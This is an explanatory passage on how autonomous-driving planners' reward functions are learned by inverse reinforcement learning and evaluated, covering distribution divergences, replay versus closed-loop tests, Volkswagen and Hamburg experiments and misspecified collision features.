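With many drives, researchers can compare how often the human and the planner do something, without pairing individual drives. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this by dividing a quantity into ranges and comparing the share that falls into each:

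KL(human‖planner) = Σ h·ln(h/q)

Here h is the human's share in a range and q is the planner's. The divergence is zero if all the shares match. Suppose a human keeps a time gap below one second 10% of the time, between one and two seconds 60%, and above two seconds 30%. The planner differs only in that it never tailgates, so its shares are 0%, 70% and 30%. The divergence is then infinite, because the planner never keeps a gap below one second and the human sometimes does. If h and q are swapped, the divergence is only 0.11.

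The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. In this example it is 0.04, out of a maximum of 0.69. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare times to collision in simulated and recorded traffic. Vehicles that followed a simple rule scored 0.062 and vehicles with a learned model scored 0.015, so the learned traffic was closer to the recordings. This similarity doesn't measure compliance with driving rules, though. The rule-based vehicles never left the drivable area, while 4.4% of the recorded ones did.

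The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for simulated traffic, uses a related method. Each model simulates the same scene 32 times. The evaluator builds histograms of speed, distance to the nearest object and other quantities from these runs, then calculates how probable the recorded drive is under them. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers this measure of human likeness to nuPlan's, which mostly checks thresholds. The Waymo measure doesn't require every simulated drive to match the recording, which suits a model that varies its behaviour. A planner that always takes its highest-value trajectory could score badly, because its 32 runs may all fall into the same few histogram bins.

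Driving can have a high likelihood and still be unsafe. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which the recorded drive contains a collision, and models lose points for avoiding it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model that learned from 52 days of human driving had the best realism score, 0.755, but more collisions than models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, the best of which scored about 0.725 for realism.

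Comparing distributions also ignores context. Suppose a human overtakes a truck on a dry road and stays behind it in the rain, while the planner does the opposite. Both overtake half the time, so the divergence is zero. Separate distributions for wet and dry roads would reveal the difference, but each split leaves fewer drives for each comparison.

### Errors that a replay test cannot show

A replay test starts every planning cycle from the human's position. Let e be the car's distance from the human path, δ the error that the planner adds in each cycle, and a the share of the old error that it fails to correct. In a closed loop,

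new e = a × old e + δ

The replay test resets the old error to zero every time, so it measures δ but not a. In the earlier example, the planner steered 5 cm too far left in every cycle and nothing corrected the car, so a was 1. With the same 5 cm error per cycle, the total error settles at 25 cm if a is 0.8, but reaches 2.9 m after twenty cycles if a is 1.1. A value above 1 might occur when the car has drifted sideways and the planner starts steering toward the next lane.

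The reset also returns the car to the human's following distance. If a reward would let the car gradually close in on a truck over half a minute, the replay test repeatedly shows only the start of the approach. The test doesn't show the jolt when the planner keeps switching between braking and accelerating, unless someone compares successive plans.

Small errors in speed grow in a similar way. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds it loses about 2% of its progress score, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. This might explain some of the disagreement between the two kinds of test, though the study doesn't prove it.

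Without running a full closed loop, Cao and colleagues test how well a planner recovers. They generate camera images from positions up to 2 m to either side of the point the human reached after four seconds, and at different distances along the road. The planner has to continue from each position, and its results count most at positions near the end of its own first plan. One model scored 62.3 on real images from the human's path, 61.0 on artificial images from the same path, and 44.2 on artificial images from the displaced positions. Switching to artificial images lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so most of the drop probably came from the displacement.

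### How well replay scores predict closed-loop driving

Distance from the human path poorly predicts closed-loop results when the planners differ in design. Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners in nuPlan and found almost no correlation between average displacement error and the closed-loop score. nuPlan's own open-loop score, which is also based on distance, correlated no better.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published results for seven driving systems on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes. The rank correlation between distance error and driving score was −0.36. The negative sign is expected, since a smaller error should go with a higher score, but with seven systems the correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score.

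Scores that apply rules to the planned trajectory do much better. NAVSIM asks for one four-second plan, simulates it without any replanning, and combines the results as follows:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Yang and colleagues class this as open-loop testing. For eight systems with results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation between this score and the Bench2Drive score was 0.90. The system that scored best on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision ranked only fifth in closed-loop testing, where it lost points for driving slowly. Three pairs of systems swapped places between the two rankings. In two of these pairs, the driving scores differed by only six or seven points, and repeated runs of the same system can differ by about five.

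In Cao and colleagues' comparison, scores from a single simulated plan had a correlation of 0.83 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, and scores from their two-stage test had a correlation of 0.89. Part of this agreement arises because the NAVSIM score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score. The 83 planners also included ten that just continue a simple fixed motion, and such a wide range of quality tends to raise a correlation. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their test predicts how a car performs on real roads.

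The choice of scenes also affects such comparisons. On ordinary recordings, a car that only holds its speed and heading scores 79% on NAVSIM, and the human driver scores 91%. On NAVSIM's filtered scenes, which exclude easy ones and those with faulty annotations, the same car scores 22% and the human 95%.

NAVSIM still does not measure style, because its formula rewards safe progress even when the driving is unlike the human's. The best evidence that distance from human driving can predict closed-loop performance is still Waymo's finding within one family of models, from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). Waymo tested the models in 30-second simulations and counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human.

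However, the researchers adjusted the models before the test so that all were about equally assertive. This made the comparison fairer but removed a difference in style that someone comparing two rewards would want to measure. Neither Waymo's study nor the others isolate the reward weights, so whether a replay test can rank two rewards correctly remains an open question.

Closed-loop results also depend on the simulated traffic. The human drive, for example, had a lower nuPlan score when the other cars reacted. Peng and colleagues tested the same planner in two kinds of traffic, and its collision rate was 2.33% among rule-based vehicles and 1.45% among learned ones. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found many scenes in which highly ranked learned traffic models did well on their own but failed when the automated car had to repeat its recorded path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*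 recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with at least one closed-loop test in which the traffic reacts.

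## Do learned rewards drive more like people than expert-tuned ones?

In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach and colleagues found that their planner chose trajectories closer to a human drive with learned rewards than with a reward that an expert had tuned by hand. The learned rewards reduced the average distance from the human path by 22% on straight roads and 4% on curvy ones. But they had several advantages over the expert in this comparison, and few other studies have compared learning with hand tuning.

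### The Volkswagen experiment

The researchers recorded human drives in a prototype car on straight and curvy roads, with object recognition switched off. Seven of the twelve features in the reward describe the car's own motion. Others cover the surroundings, including the kerbs and places where the car may have to stop, such as zebra crossings. One feature discourages the car from creeping forward where it should stop completely.

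A motion-planning expert tuned one set of weights for general driving. Rosbach and colleagues played back each training drive twice, once with the expert's weights in the planner and once with random weights, and stored the roughly 4,000 candidates from every planning cycle. This gave them four sets of candidates, two for straight roads and two for curvy ones. They trained one reward on each set, starting from the weights that had produced that set.

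By the end of training, the expected value difference had fallen by 67% on curvy roads and 63% on straight ones, and the expected distance had fallen by 54% and 44%, respectively. Both measures depend on the overall size of the weights as well as on the driving they produce. In his doctoral thesis, *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving*, Rosbach (2024) notes that the weights often grow during training and suggests rescaling them or dividing the value difference by the value of the demonstration.

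The next test avoids this problem because the size of the weights does not affect which candidate has the highest value. The researchers ran the planner on separate test roads and, in each planning cycle, measured how far its highest-value trajectory lay from the human path.

| Test road | Planning cycles | Starting weights | Fall in mean distance after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 944 | Random | 73% |
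| Straight | 944 | Expert | 22% |
| Curvy | 369 | Random | 43% |
| Curvy | 369 | Expert | 4% |

In training, results improved more on curvy roads than on straight ones, but in testing they improved more on straight roads. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the strong result on straight roads to an easier learning task. Another possible explanation is that weights learned on one set of curves suit other curves less well.

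When learning started from the expert's weights, the distance also varied less from cycle to cycle, which the researchers interpret as greater stability. But this was a replay test, so it cannot show whether the car would drive more steadily on its own.

### How much better than the expert?

Each percentage in the table compares a learned reward with the weights it started from, so the 73% is an improvement over random weights, not over the expert-tuned ones. On straight roads, the reward that started from random weights ended at 27% of its original distance from the human's driving. It is therefore closer to the human than the expert-tuned reward only if the expert-tuned reward's distance was more than 27% of that original distance. On curvy roads, the threshold is 57%.

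Rosbach and colleagues conclude that learning can exceed expert tuning "without prior domain knowledge". Only the rewards that started from random weights can support that conclusion, because the other two had the expert's knowledge built in. They report that the learned rewards had a lower expected distance on the test roads than the expert's reward, which is some support, but the difference may partly reflect larger weights. "Without prior domain knowledge" also applies only to the weights, because people still chose the features and the discount.

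The comparison that started from the expert's weights is easier to interpret. The 22% improvement on separate straight test roads is clear, but the 4% on curvy roads is much less certain, partly because the test was short. According to Rosbach, fifteen minutes of driving in the follow-up study produced about 5,000 planning cycles. At that rate, the 369 cycles on curvy roads cover just over a minute, and the 944 on straight roads just under three. Neighbouring cycles show almost the same scene, so if the scene changes every five seconds, the curvy test contains about 13 different scenes. The researchers played back the test roads several times, which makes the average more stable but adds no new curves.

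On the other hand, 4% may understate the gain. Rosbach points out that the distance cannot reach zero, because the planner has a limited set of candidates and its search involves randomness. Suppose the average distance was 10 units with the expert-tuned reward and 8 for the closest candidates. A 4% fall, from 10 to 9.6, would remove a fifth of the distance that any reward could have removed. Rosbach already calculates the closest candidate in every cycle to find demonstrations, so researchers could subtract that candidate's distance and compare only the avoidable part.

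It is also hard to say whether a passenger would notice the 22% fall, because the measure combines distance with heading and so cannot be converted to centimetres.

### Advantages the expert did not have

The expert had to find one set of weights for all roads, while the computer could fit one set to straight roads and another to curvy ones. Suppose the best weight on distance from the lane centre is 4 on straight roads and 1 in curves. An expert choosing a single weight might settle on 2 and do worse than the computer on both kinds of road, even if they knew both of the best values. In his thesis, Rosbach describes the result more narrowly, as tuning for a specific situation outperforming a single hand-made reward.

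To separate the effect of learning from the effect of specialising, the study would need two more rewards: one that the expert tuned for each kind of road, and one that the computer learned from all the roads together. (The follow-up by Rosbach and colleagues compares several kinds of learned reward, but that is a different question.)

Rosbach argues for automation partly because it saves effort. He accepts that experts can tune a reward, but they may have to retune it whenever the features or other parts of the system change, which in practice keeps the number of features small. Automatic tuning makes it feasible to add features and to keep separate rewards for different situations. This is a good reason to automate even if a patient expert could match the result, but *Driving with Style* does not report how long the expert worked or how long it took to build and run the learning system.

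The two rewards were also built for different purposes. The expert tuned one for general driving, while the learned one was fitted to reproduce particular human drives, and the test measured closeness to human drives. If the driver tended to cut corners, a reward that copied this would score better than one that kept the car neatly in its lane. The expert's reward might have scored better if the expert had been asked to imitate the driver.

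A related concern is that the same distance measure is used both to select the training demonstrations and to evaluate the result. The researchers have a reasonable answer, because training matches average features and does not minimise the distance itself. If the twelve features described the driver's style badly, the distance could stay large even when the features matched. The test roads were also separate from the training roads. So the choice of measure does not guarantee the improvement, but the result would be more convincing with a second measure that played no part in training, such as the difference in jerk or speed, or the judgement of passengers who don't know which reward the car is using.

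Closeness is also weak evidence of safe driving. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which training on distance from an expert's path failed to separate safe alternatives from ones likely to end in a collision. Rosbach and colleagues' planner has fixed safety constraints that apply whatever the weights are, but it was tested with object recognition off. The constraints therefore had no recognised traffic to deal with, so the tests don't show how well they protect against collisions.

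Because the study had no traffic, it also doesn't show whether a learned reward keeps a more human gap to the car ahead or merges more like a person. The researchers chose this setting because experts first tune the basic features in static surroundings, then tune more abstract ones relative to them. The comparison is therefore fair for the first stage of tuning but doesn't test the later stages. Rosbach and colleagues also mention real-world tests in support of their conclusion, but the results they report all come from playback.

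### What a fair comparison needs

The learned and expert-tuned rewards should be tested in the same planner, with the same features, discount and constraints. *Driving with Style* largely meets this condition, but the candidates the planner generates also depend on the reward. One test could use both rewards to select from the same stored candidates, so that only the selection differs. A second could have the planner generate candidates separately under each reward, as it would in a car.

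The expert should also have the same information as the computer, including the training recordings and the measure that will decide the result, and should be allowed to tune as many separate rewards as the computer learns. If the aim is to copy one driver, the expert should know that and be able to compare each attempt with the driver's recordings.

Effort is harder to equalise. Hand tuning takes an expert's time, and every attempt needs testing. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) say in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, a study from the Chinese technology company Baidu, that engineers need thousands of driving scenarios or more to judge a single set of parameters. Learning shifts much of the work to recording and filtering drives and maintaining the training software. A fair study would record the hours and computing used for each method and report the results at several points,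 because the expert might be ahead after a day and the learned reward after a month. Which point matters to a company would depend on how many car models it has to tune.

One expert is not enough to represent hand tuning. Suppose five experts tune the same planner, and their average distances from human driving range from 8 to 12, with a mean of 10. A learned reward with a distance of 9.6 beats the average expert by 4% but loses to the best one. If a study includes only one expert, readers can't tell whether the learned reward beat a strong tuner or a weak one. One set of random starting weights is not enough either, because an unlucky draw makes the improvement from learning look larger. Including several human drivers would also help, since some styles may be easier to describe with the available features.

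Finally, the test should use roads that were not used to train or tune either reward. It should count roads or separate drives instead of planning cycles, so that one long road can't supply most of the data. If learning made no difference, the learned reward would still come closer to the human on at least seven of ten roads about 17% of the time, but on at least nine of ten only about 1% of the time. Nine wins out of ten would therefore be fairly strong evidence that learning helped.

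### Other tests against hand tuning

*Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) has some of these features. It compared learning with hand tuning in simulation and on a real autonomous vehicle, and found that learning performed better and required less involvement from the expert. The real-vehicle test is stronger evidence than replay in one respect, because it tested the driving in a closed loop. The expert demonstrates preferences that they would otherwise have to express as parameters, so the two methods can aim at the same goal. However, better performance is a broader claim than closer resemblance to human driving.

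Much of the other work on learned driving rewards makes no such comparison. Rosbach and colleagues describe *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) as learning rewards for a single task in a local trajectory planner. Success at one task cannot show whether learned rewards work better than those an expert tunes for general driving.

Gu, Dolan and Lee (2016), in *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, also studied a single task, in which four people drove around obstacles marked with cones on a closed course. Each person drove each layout four times, and the researchers merged the four runs into one smoothed demonstration. Their planner has five weights for the path and three limits on acceleration. For each driver and layout, they searched by computer for the values that brought the planned path and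 speed closest to the demonstration.

With one obstacle, the average error was 0.12 m in the path and 0.23 m/s in speed. Gu and colleagues then applied the same values to a layout with two obstacles on the same side. The path error rose about fourfold to 0.49 m, and the speed error rose to 3.4 m/s, or about 12 km/h. They attribute the increase to natural variation in human driving and too few demonstrations. They did not test a hand-tuned planner, so it is unclear whether an expert's values would have worked any better in the new layout.

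Their method searches directly for the weights with the smallest error, without the probability model of how people choose that maximum entropy IRL uses. A direct search like this would be a useful third method in a fair comparison, alongside maximum entropy IRL and expert tuning. If it came as close to the human drives as maximum entropy IRL, the advantage over the expert would come from automation and data, not from the probability model.

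Fan and colleagues at Baidu used far more data, starting with more than 1,000 hours of expert driving and keeping 718 million recorded moments after filtering. For each scene, their method compares the human trajectory with randomly generated ones and trains a small neural network to give the human trajectory the better score. They use the name GAN (generative adversarial network) for the alternative, which trains a network to tell human from random trajectories without distinguishing between scenes.

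Neither reward led to a collision in more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each. The reward that compared trajectories scene by scene gave a smoother ride, keeping jerk along the road within the set limit 97.8% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the GAN reward. Sideways jerk stayed within its limit about equally often for both, at 82.8% and 82.6%, perhaps because the experiment tuned only the car's speed along a given path.

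These results favour comparing trajectories within a scene, which the Volkswagen method also does. They don't show that either reward beats a hand-tuned one, because Fan and colleagues didn't test one, even though they wanted to replace hand tuning. Their simulation table also doesn't measure similarity to human driving. They used the learned reward to drive more than 25,000 miles on roads in under four months, which shows that engineers can use one outside the laboratory. However, they describe the outcome only as good performance and give no rate of interventions or near misses.

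A recent comparison had a more even result. In *PLAN-S*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) added either a hand-designed or a learned cost to WoTE, a planner that chooses from 256 trajectories using its own learned reward. The score on the NAVSIM benchmark rose from 88.29 to 89.36 with the hand-designed cost, 89.07 with the learned one, and 88.88 with the two combined. The gains came mainly from better times to collision. The hand-designed cost led the learned one by only 0.29 points, so another training run might reverse the order.

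The learned cost did much better on difficult scenes. In the 990 scenes where the original planner scored below 70, it averaged 56.47, compared with 39.27 for the hand-designed cost. The hand-designed cost did better in the other 11,000-plus scenes. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the two costs are useful in different situations. Always choosing the better one for each scene would give a score of 91.78.

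Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers defined difficulty. Suppose two equally good planners each fail in a random 10% of scenes. The second planner will look far better in the scenes where the first fails, because it succeeds in 90% of them, and worse in the remaining scenes, because it still fails in 10% of those. The hand-designed cost scored almost the same as WoTE outside the difficult scenes, while the learned cost differed from it more. Selecting scenes where WoTE did badly could therefore favour the learned cost. Sorting the scenes by traffic density or road layout would avoid this.

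The study also provides little evidence about human likeness, which NAVSIM does not measure. Some of the learned cost's training targets came from WoTE's own map of the scene, so the cost was not learned purely from human demonstrations. When the researchers removed the part of the model that adapts to driving style, the score rose slightly, from 89.07 to 89.14.

Hand tuning remains common. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the traditional way of building a cost function as manual trial and error, and recommends IRL to capture finer differences in style. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) report in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* that engineers typically still tune planner weights by testing them before deployment and then leave them fixed. In their system, a language model adjusts the balance between the weights, but an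 expert still sets the basic scale, and the model cannot change the large penalty for a high risk of collision.

Rosbach also proposes that a car with a learned reward could fall back on expert-tuned weights when the learned ones lead to inappropriate behaviour. The car would need a way to recognise such behaviour without relying on the learned reward, because it chose the behaviour for scoring highest on that reward.

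## Does knowing the situation in advance make a better reward?

A reward fitted to one kind of road situation can use weights that would be wrong in others, so knowing the situation should help. In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach and colleagues tested whether a car must be told the situation or can infer it. Their neural network received no situation labels, yet it chose trajectories about as close to human driving as those chosen using separate rewards fitted to each situation, except in plain lane following, where it did worse.

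### Why one set of weights fails

Keeping to the lane centre matters on a straight road, but drivers often move away from it in bends. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which drivers take a shorter line through curves and move away from oncoming traffic, especially trucks. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) cites a simulator study, limited to three artificial curves, that found curve cutting among the most common ways of taking both left and right turns.

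Suppose a driver drifts sideways on a straight road and steers back to the centre, but cuts the next bend. In each scene, the planner compares two options on two features, whose values are again invented.

| Scene | Option | Distance from lane centre | Lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Return to the centre | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Straight road | Stay off centre | 1 | 0 |
| Bend | Follow the centre | 0 | 3 |
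| Bend | Cut the bend | 1 | 2.6 |

With the weight on lateral acceleration set to 1, the planner returns to the centre on the straight road if the weight on distance from the centre is above 0.625, and it cuts the bend if that weight is below 0.4, so no single weight does both. A weight of 0.5 gets both scenes wrong, because the car stays off centre on the straight road and follows the centre through the bend.

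More recordings of the same driver would not solve this. An engineer could add a feature, such as distance from the line people usually take through a bend, or let the weights change with the situation.

### Four ways to set the weights

*Driving Style Encoder* compares four methods, all based on maximum entropy IRL and the same 15 features. Seven features describe the car's motion, four describe the surroundings, and four describe broader qualities of a trajectory, such as its progress and the room it leaves for manoeuvres.

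The simplest method fits one linear reward to the whole route. The situation-informed baseline fits a separate linear reward to each of the four known situations, for a total of 60 weights. The other two methods have to infer the situation.

One of these sorts the human drives into clusters by expectation maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two steps. It begins with several rewards that have random weights. In the first step, it calculates the probability β that a human drive belongs to cluster c:

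β(c) = ψ(c) · p(human drive | θ(c)) / Σ ψ · p

θ(c) is the cluster's set of weights, and ψ(c) is its prior probability, meaning how common the cluster is. The sum runs over all the clusters. In the second step, the computer sets each cluster's ψ to its average β over the drives and refits the cluster's weights, counting each drive in proportion to its β for that cluster. It then repeats both steps.

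In the example, suppose cluster A has a weight of 1 on distance from the centre and cluster B has a weight of 0.2. If the two clusters are equally common, the drive that cut the bend has a 0.61 probability of belonging to B, so it influences B's weights more than A's. If A is four times as common as B, that probability falls to 0.28, and the drive mostly trains A's reward, which is the wrong one.

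A car on the road has no human drive to classify, so Rosbach and colleagues use the best trajectory from the planner's previous cycle instead. This could make a mistake persist. If the car wrongly enters the bend with A's weights, it follows the centre, and that trajectory looks more like A than B.

The fourth method uses a neural network to predict new weights for every planning cycle:

1. After each cycle, the network receives 15 features and 8 action values for every candidate trajectory. The action values are steering angles and accelerations at set points.
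2. Five blocks of layers condense each candidate separately into a smaller set of numbers.
3. Eight further layers combine the candidates and produce 15 weights.
4. The software averages these weights with those from recent cycles, and the planner uses the average in the next cycle.

The network thus infers the situation from what the car could do next. In a sharp bend, for example, every candidate that stays on the road has either a low speed or a high lateral acceleration.

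Training uses the same gradient as for a single reward. An extra factor converts the desired change in the weights θ into changes in the network's parameters Θ:

∂L/∂Θ = (expected F − demonstrated F) · ∂θ/∂Θ

### The Hamburg results

The researchers divided three drives over the Hamburg route into training and test stretches. During training, the expected distance from the human drive fell by 78% with the network, 74% with the clusters and 60% with the single reward. These percentages exaggerate the differences somewhat, because the network and the clusters started from a higher distance. Expected distance also falls when the weights only increase in size.

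The replay test measured the distance between the human path and the trajectory with the highest value, which avoids both problems.

| Situation | Test cycles | Network compared with clusters | Network compared with situation-informed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp curves | 187 | 21% closer to the human | About equal |
| Stops with turns at lights | 232 | 21% closer | About equal |
| Stops at lights without a turn | 217 | About equal | 13% closer |
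| Lane following | 224 | Further away | Further away |

At about five planning cycles a second, each row covers less than a minute of driving, so the result for sharp curves may depend on just a few bends.

Rosbach and colleagues attribute the network's poor result in lane following partly to advantages the other methods had. One cluster had a dominant prior, which helps when the car is in the most common situation. The situation-informed reward had overfitted to straight stretches, which presumably helped because the test stretch closely resembled the training ones. The network also kept changing its weights on a road where constant weights would have been enough.

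The study does not show how much knowing the situation in advance helps, because the single reward for the whole route appears only in the training results. The study also did not test an expert-tuned reward.

### What a situation-informed baseline shows

Beating an expert-tuned baseline shows little about how much a learned reward could still improve or what limits it. A situation-informed baseline helps answer both questions.

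Suppose the mean distance from the human path is 12 for a single reward, 10 for a network and 9 for the situation-informed rewards, while the closest candidates are at 7. Knowing the situation in advance then reduces the distance by 3 units, and the network achieves 2 of those without that information. The situation-informed rewards are still 2 units above the closest candidates, perhaps because a feature is missing or the driver behaves differently within one situation. If the situation-informed rewards had scored 11.5, recognising the same four situations better would hardly help, and the engineers should look at the features first.

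A method could outperform the baseline. If training finds the best weights, the four separate rewards give the human drives in the training data at least as high a likelihood as a single reward does, because all four could use the single reward's weights. This may not hold on new roads, because the separate rewards can overfit. A higher likelihood also does not always mean a shorter distance.

The labels are also coarse. A single label covers both braking for a traffic light and pulling away from it, but a shortfall in speed should count for little before a red light and for more once it turns green. A network can change this weight during the stop, while a situation-informed reward keeps it fixed. This might explain the network's 13% advantage at such stops, though the study did not test it.

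### The attention-based sequel

Averaging the weights over recent cycles makes them steadier but slower to adapt. In the sequel, an hour of driving produced about 17,000 planning cycles, so ten cycles took about two seconds. If the right weight drops from 4 to 1 at the start of a bend, a plain average over ten cycles is still 2.5 after one second.

Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Planning on the fast lane*, addressed this with attention, a technique by which a network learns how much each of its inputs should count. Their network uses it twice. It first gives more influence to candidates that resemble the demonstrated driving, and condenses them into a short description of the situation. A second part then looks at the last ten descriptions and decides how to mix the ten corresponding rewards:

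next reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₁₀R₁₀

The mixing weights w add up to 1. The researchers trained this part on the next cycle's demonstration, so it learned when to keep the old reward and when to switch.

The method was tested on a simulated oval with several lanes and stop signs. Up to 15 other cars drove at 25 to 35 km/h while the automated car aimed for 70 km/h, so it often had to overtake.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Mean distance of the chosen trajectory |
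|---|---|---|
| One linear reward | 15 | 0.116 |
| Network from *Driving Style Encoder* | 22.6 million | 0.088 |
| Attention network | 4.55 million | 0.086 |
| Attention network with extra training on distance | 4.55 million | 0.081 |

The best network came 30% closer to the demonstrations than the single reward, but the older network was already 24% closer. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the weights change at all. Attention mainly cut the number of parameters, to about a fifth. The last improvement, from 0.086 to 0.081, came from training the network to favour candidates near the demonstration, which is close to what the test measures.

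The demonstrations came from another planner, not from people. That planner had a hand-tuned reward and an extra step for selecting the final trajectory. Rosbach and colleagues switched off the extra step and tested whether changing weights could reproduce its choices. The results therefore show how well the network copies an expert's software. They don't include a situation-informed baseline. A video shows the network driving in a closed loop without a separate collision check, but the researchers report no collision rate.

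### Newer context-dependent rewards

Other work also suggests that adapting the weights helps most in complicated scenes. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, trained a network to predict each vehicle's cost weights from the vehicles' recent motion and, where available, a map. In 50 simulated trials per scenario, they compared it with a version that estimates the weights without the network. When five cars merged from a ramp, the average trajectory error was 11.03 with the network and 13.37 without it. When two vehicles swapped places, the error was 0.13 with the network and 0.12 without it.

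In the two-vehicle case, the network's estimate of the true weights was also worse on average (an error of 0.20, compared with 0.11), although results varied widely between trials. Even so, the version with the network had no collisions in either scenario, while the version without it had two in each.

Another approach keeps the weights constant and adapts the features. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that context often changes how much a feature matters while the person's preference stays the same. For example, a robot arm should keep away from a stove only when the stove is hot, but the arm's owner values safety either way. Their method learns an adjusted version of each feature by showing people two scenes and asking which one respects that feature better.

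In simulations, the method reached the same accuracy as the methods it was compared with using a tenth as many answers. With only five to ten answers, it was up to 15% more accurate. A study with 12 people showed that they could teach it their preferences. However, all these tests used a robot arm.

In the earlier example, multiplying the distance from the lane centre by 0.3 in bends would solve the problem while keeping the weight at 1. Multiplying the weight by 0.3 in bends instead would have the same effect on the planner, but if the feature is adjusted, an engineer could plot the adjustment against the sharpness of the bend and check whether it makes sense.

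A more recent clustering method, from *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), uses a network with memory to estimate which of a few rewards is active at each moment, and can penalise rapid switching. In recordings of mice in a maze, it found three goals: reaching water, going home and exploring. It also predicted the animals' moves better than an earlier method that looks back over a fixed number of steps. The study did not cover driving, and the method analyses complete recordings, whereas a car has to choose its weights before it acts.

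Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many clustering methods require the number of clusters to be fixed in advance and make it hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the clustering or the reward learning. Their method groups similar behaviour first and then fits a reward to each group, so engineers can check the two stages separately.

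*HAD-Gen* (2025) instead groups driving by risk, based on time gaps and times to collision, and learns one reward per group. This captures differences in style, but a cautious driver's reward has the same weights on a straight road and in a bend.

### The cost of changing weights

An engineer can read a list of 15 weights and ask whether each is sensible, but the network in *Driving Style Encoder* produced a new list for each of the 860 test cycles. If the car makes a strange choice, the engineer has to find out which weights the car was using and why the network produced them. The attention network helps somewhat by showing which candidates had the most influence, but this doesn't explain why a particular weight rose or fell.

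Rosbach and colleagues report that the weights vary more in more complex situations, where an engineer would most want to understand them. But some of the variation is probably noise, since they also say that high variation may have hurt the network in lane following, the simplest situation, and they plan to reduce it.

Small changes in weights can also interrupt a manoeuvre. In the first truck example, the car overtakes gently if the weight on lateral acceleration is just below 2 and stays behind the truck if it is just above 2. A network whose output alternates between 1.9 and 2.1 could make the car repeatedly start to pull out and then abort. A replay test would not show this effect on the car's path.

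Even constant weights can cause problems that a fit to single moments doesn't reveal. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted weights to individual moments of human driving, and these explained the drivers' choices better than equal weights did. But the fit could not account for problems that build up over time, such as two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place, so the paper changed several weights before using them in the planner.

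Engineers can limit the testing by letting the car choose only from weights they have already checked. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) gave a racing controller 26 sets of weights: 11 for straights, 11 for curves and 4 compromises. Each set had to work safely around the whole track on its own, so the controller drove acceptably even before it had learned when to use each one. Testing the sets separately still doesn't measure the effects of switching between them.

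A looser option is to let a network choose each weight freely within fixed positive bounds, while the controller's safety constraints stay the same. Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*. In simulated racing, their training method matched a standard method's best result with up to 70.6% fewer samples. The network learned from racing performance, so the results are not evidence about human driving style.

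Bounds rule out extreme weights, including negative ones, which would reward jerk instead of penalising it. The output layer of the *Driving Style Encoder* network does not itself prevent negative weights. Testing only the highest and lowest permitted weights can miss behaviour that occurs between them. In the truck example, the gentle overtake appears only at middle weights, so a tester who tried only 0.25 and 3 would never see it.

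Further training can also invalidate earlier test results. *Situation Awareness for Driver-Centric Driving Style Adaptation* (2024) reports that networks predicting one driver's behaviour worked well at first, but forgot earlier learning when the researchers updated them repeatedly. If a network that sets reward weights did the same, an update meant to improve how the car drives in bends could change how it drives on straight roads, and engineers would have to test both again.

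## Why can a reward learned from safe driving cause crashes?

A reward learned from safe driving can cause crashes if its features misrepresent what drivers treat as dangerous. Learning adjusts the weights on those features to fit the recorded drives, and if the collision feature is badly designed, the best fit may give collisions almost no penalty. In 2021, Siebinga and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found this problem in a published model of human drivers. They fitted rewards to crash-free lane changes on German motorways. When they put simulated cars with these rewards into the same scenes, 27% of the cars collided and another 15% left the road.

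### A model built to predict other drivers

In 2018, Sadigh and colleagues published one of the first planners that predict how a nearby driver would respond to each action the automated car might take, and choose the car's action accordingly. The planner assumes that the other driver maximises a reward, which it learns by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Sadigh and colleagues had tested the planner with people in a simplified top-down simulation, much like a video game, but had not checked its driver model against real traffic. To do that, Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the driver model from the published mathematics and code.

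The test also applies to automated cars. A car that planned with this reward would do the same calculation and make the same choices in these scenes, unless a fixed constraint stopped it. The Delft model had no constraint against collisions, so the test shows which choices the reward leads to without one.

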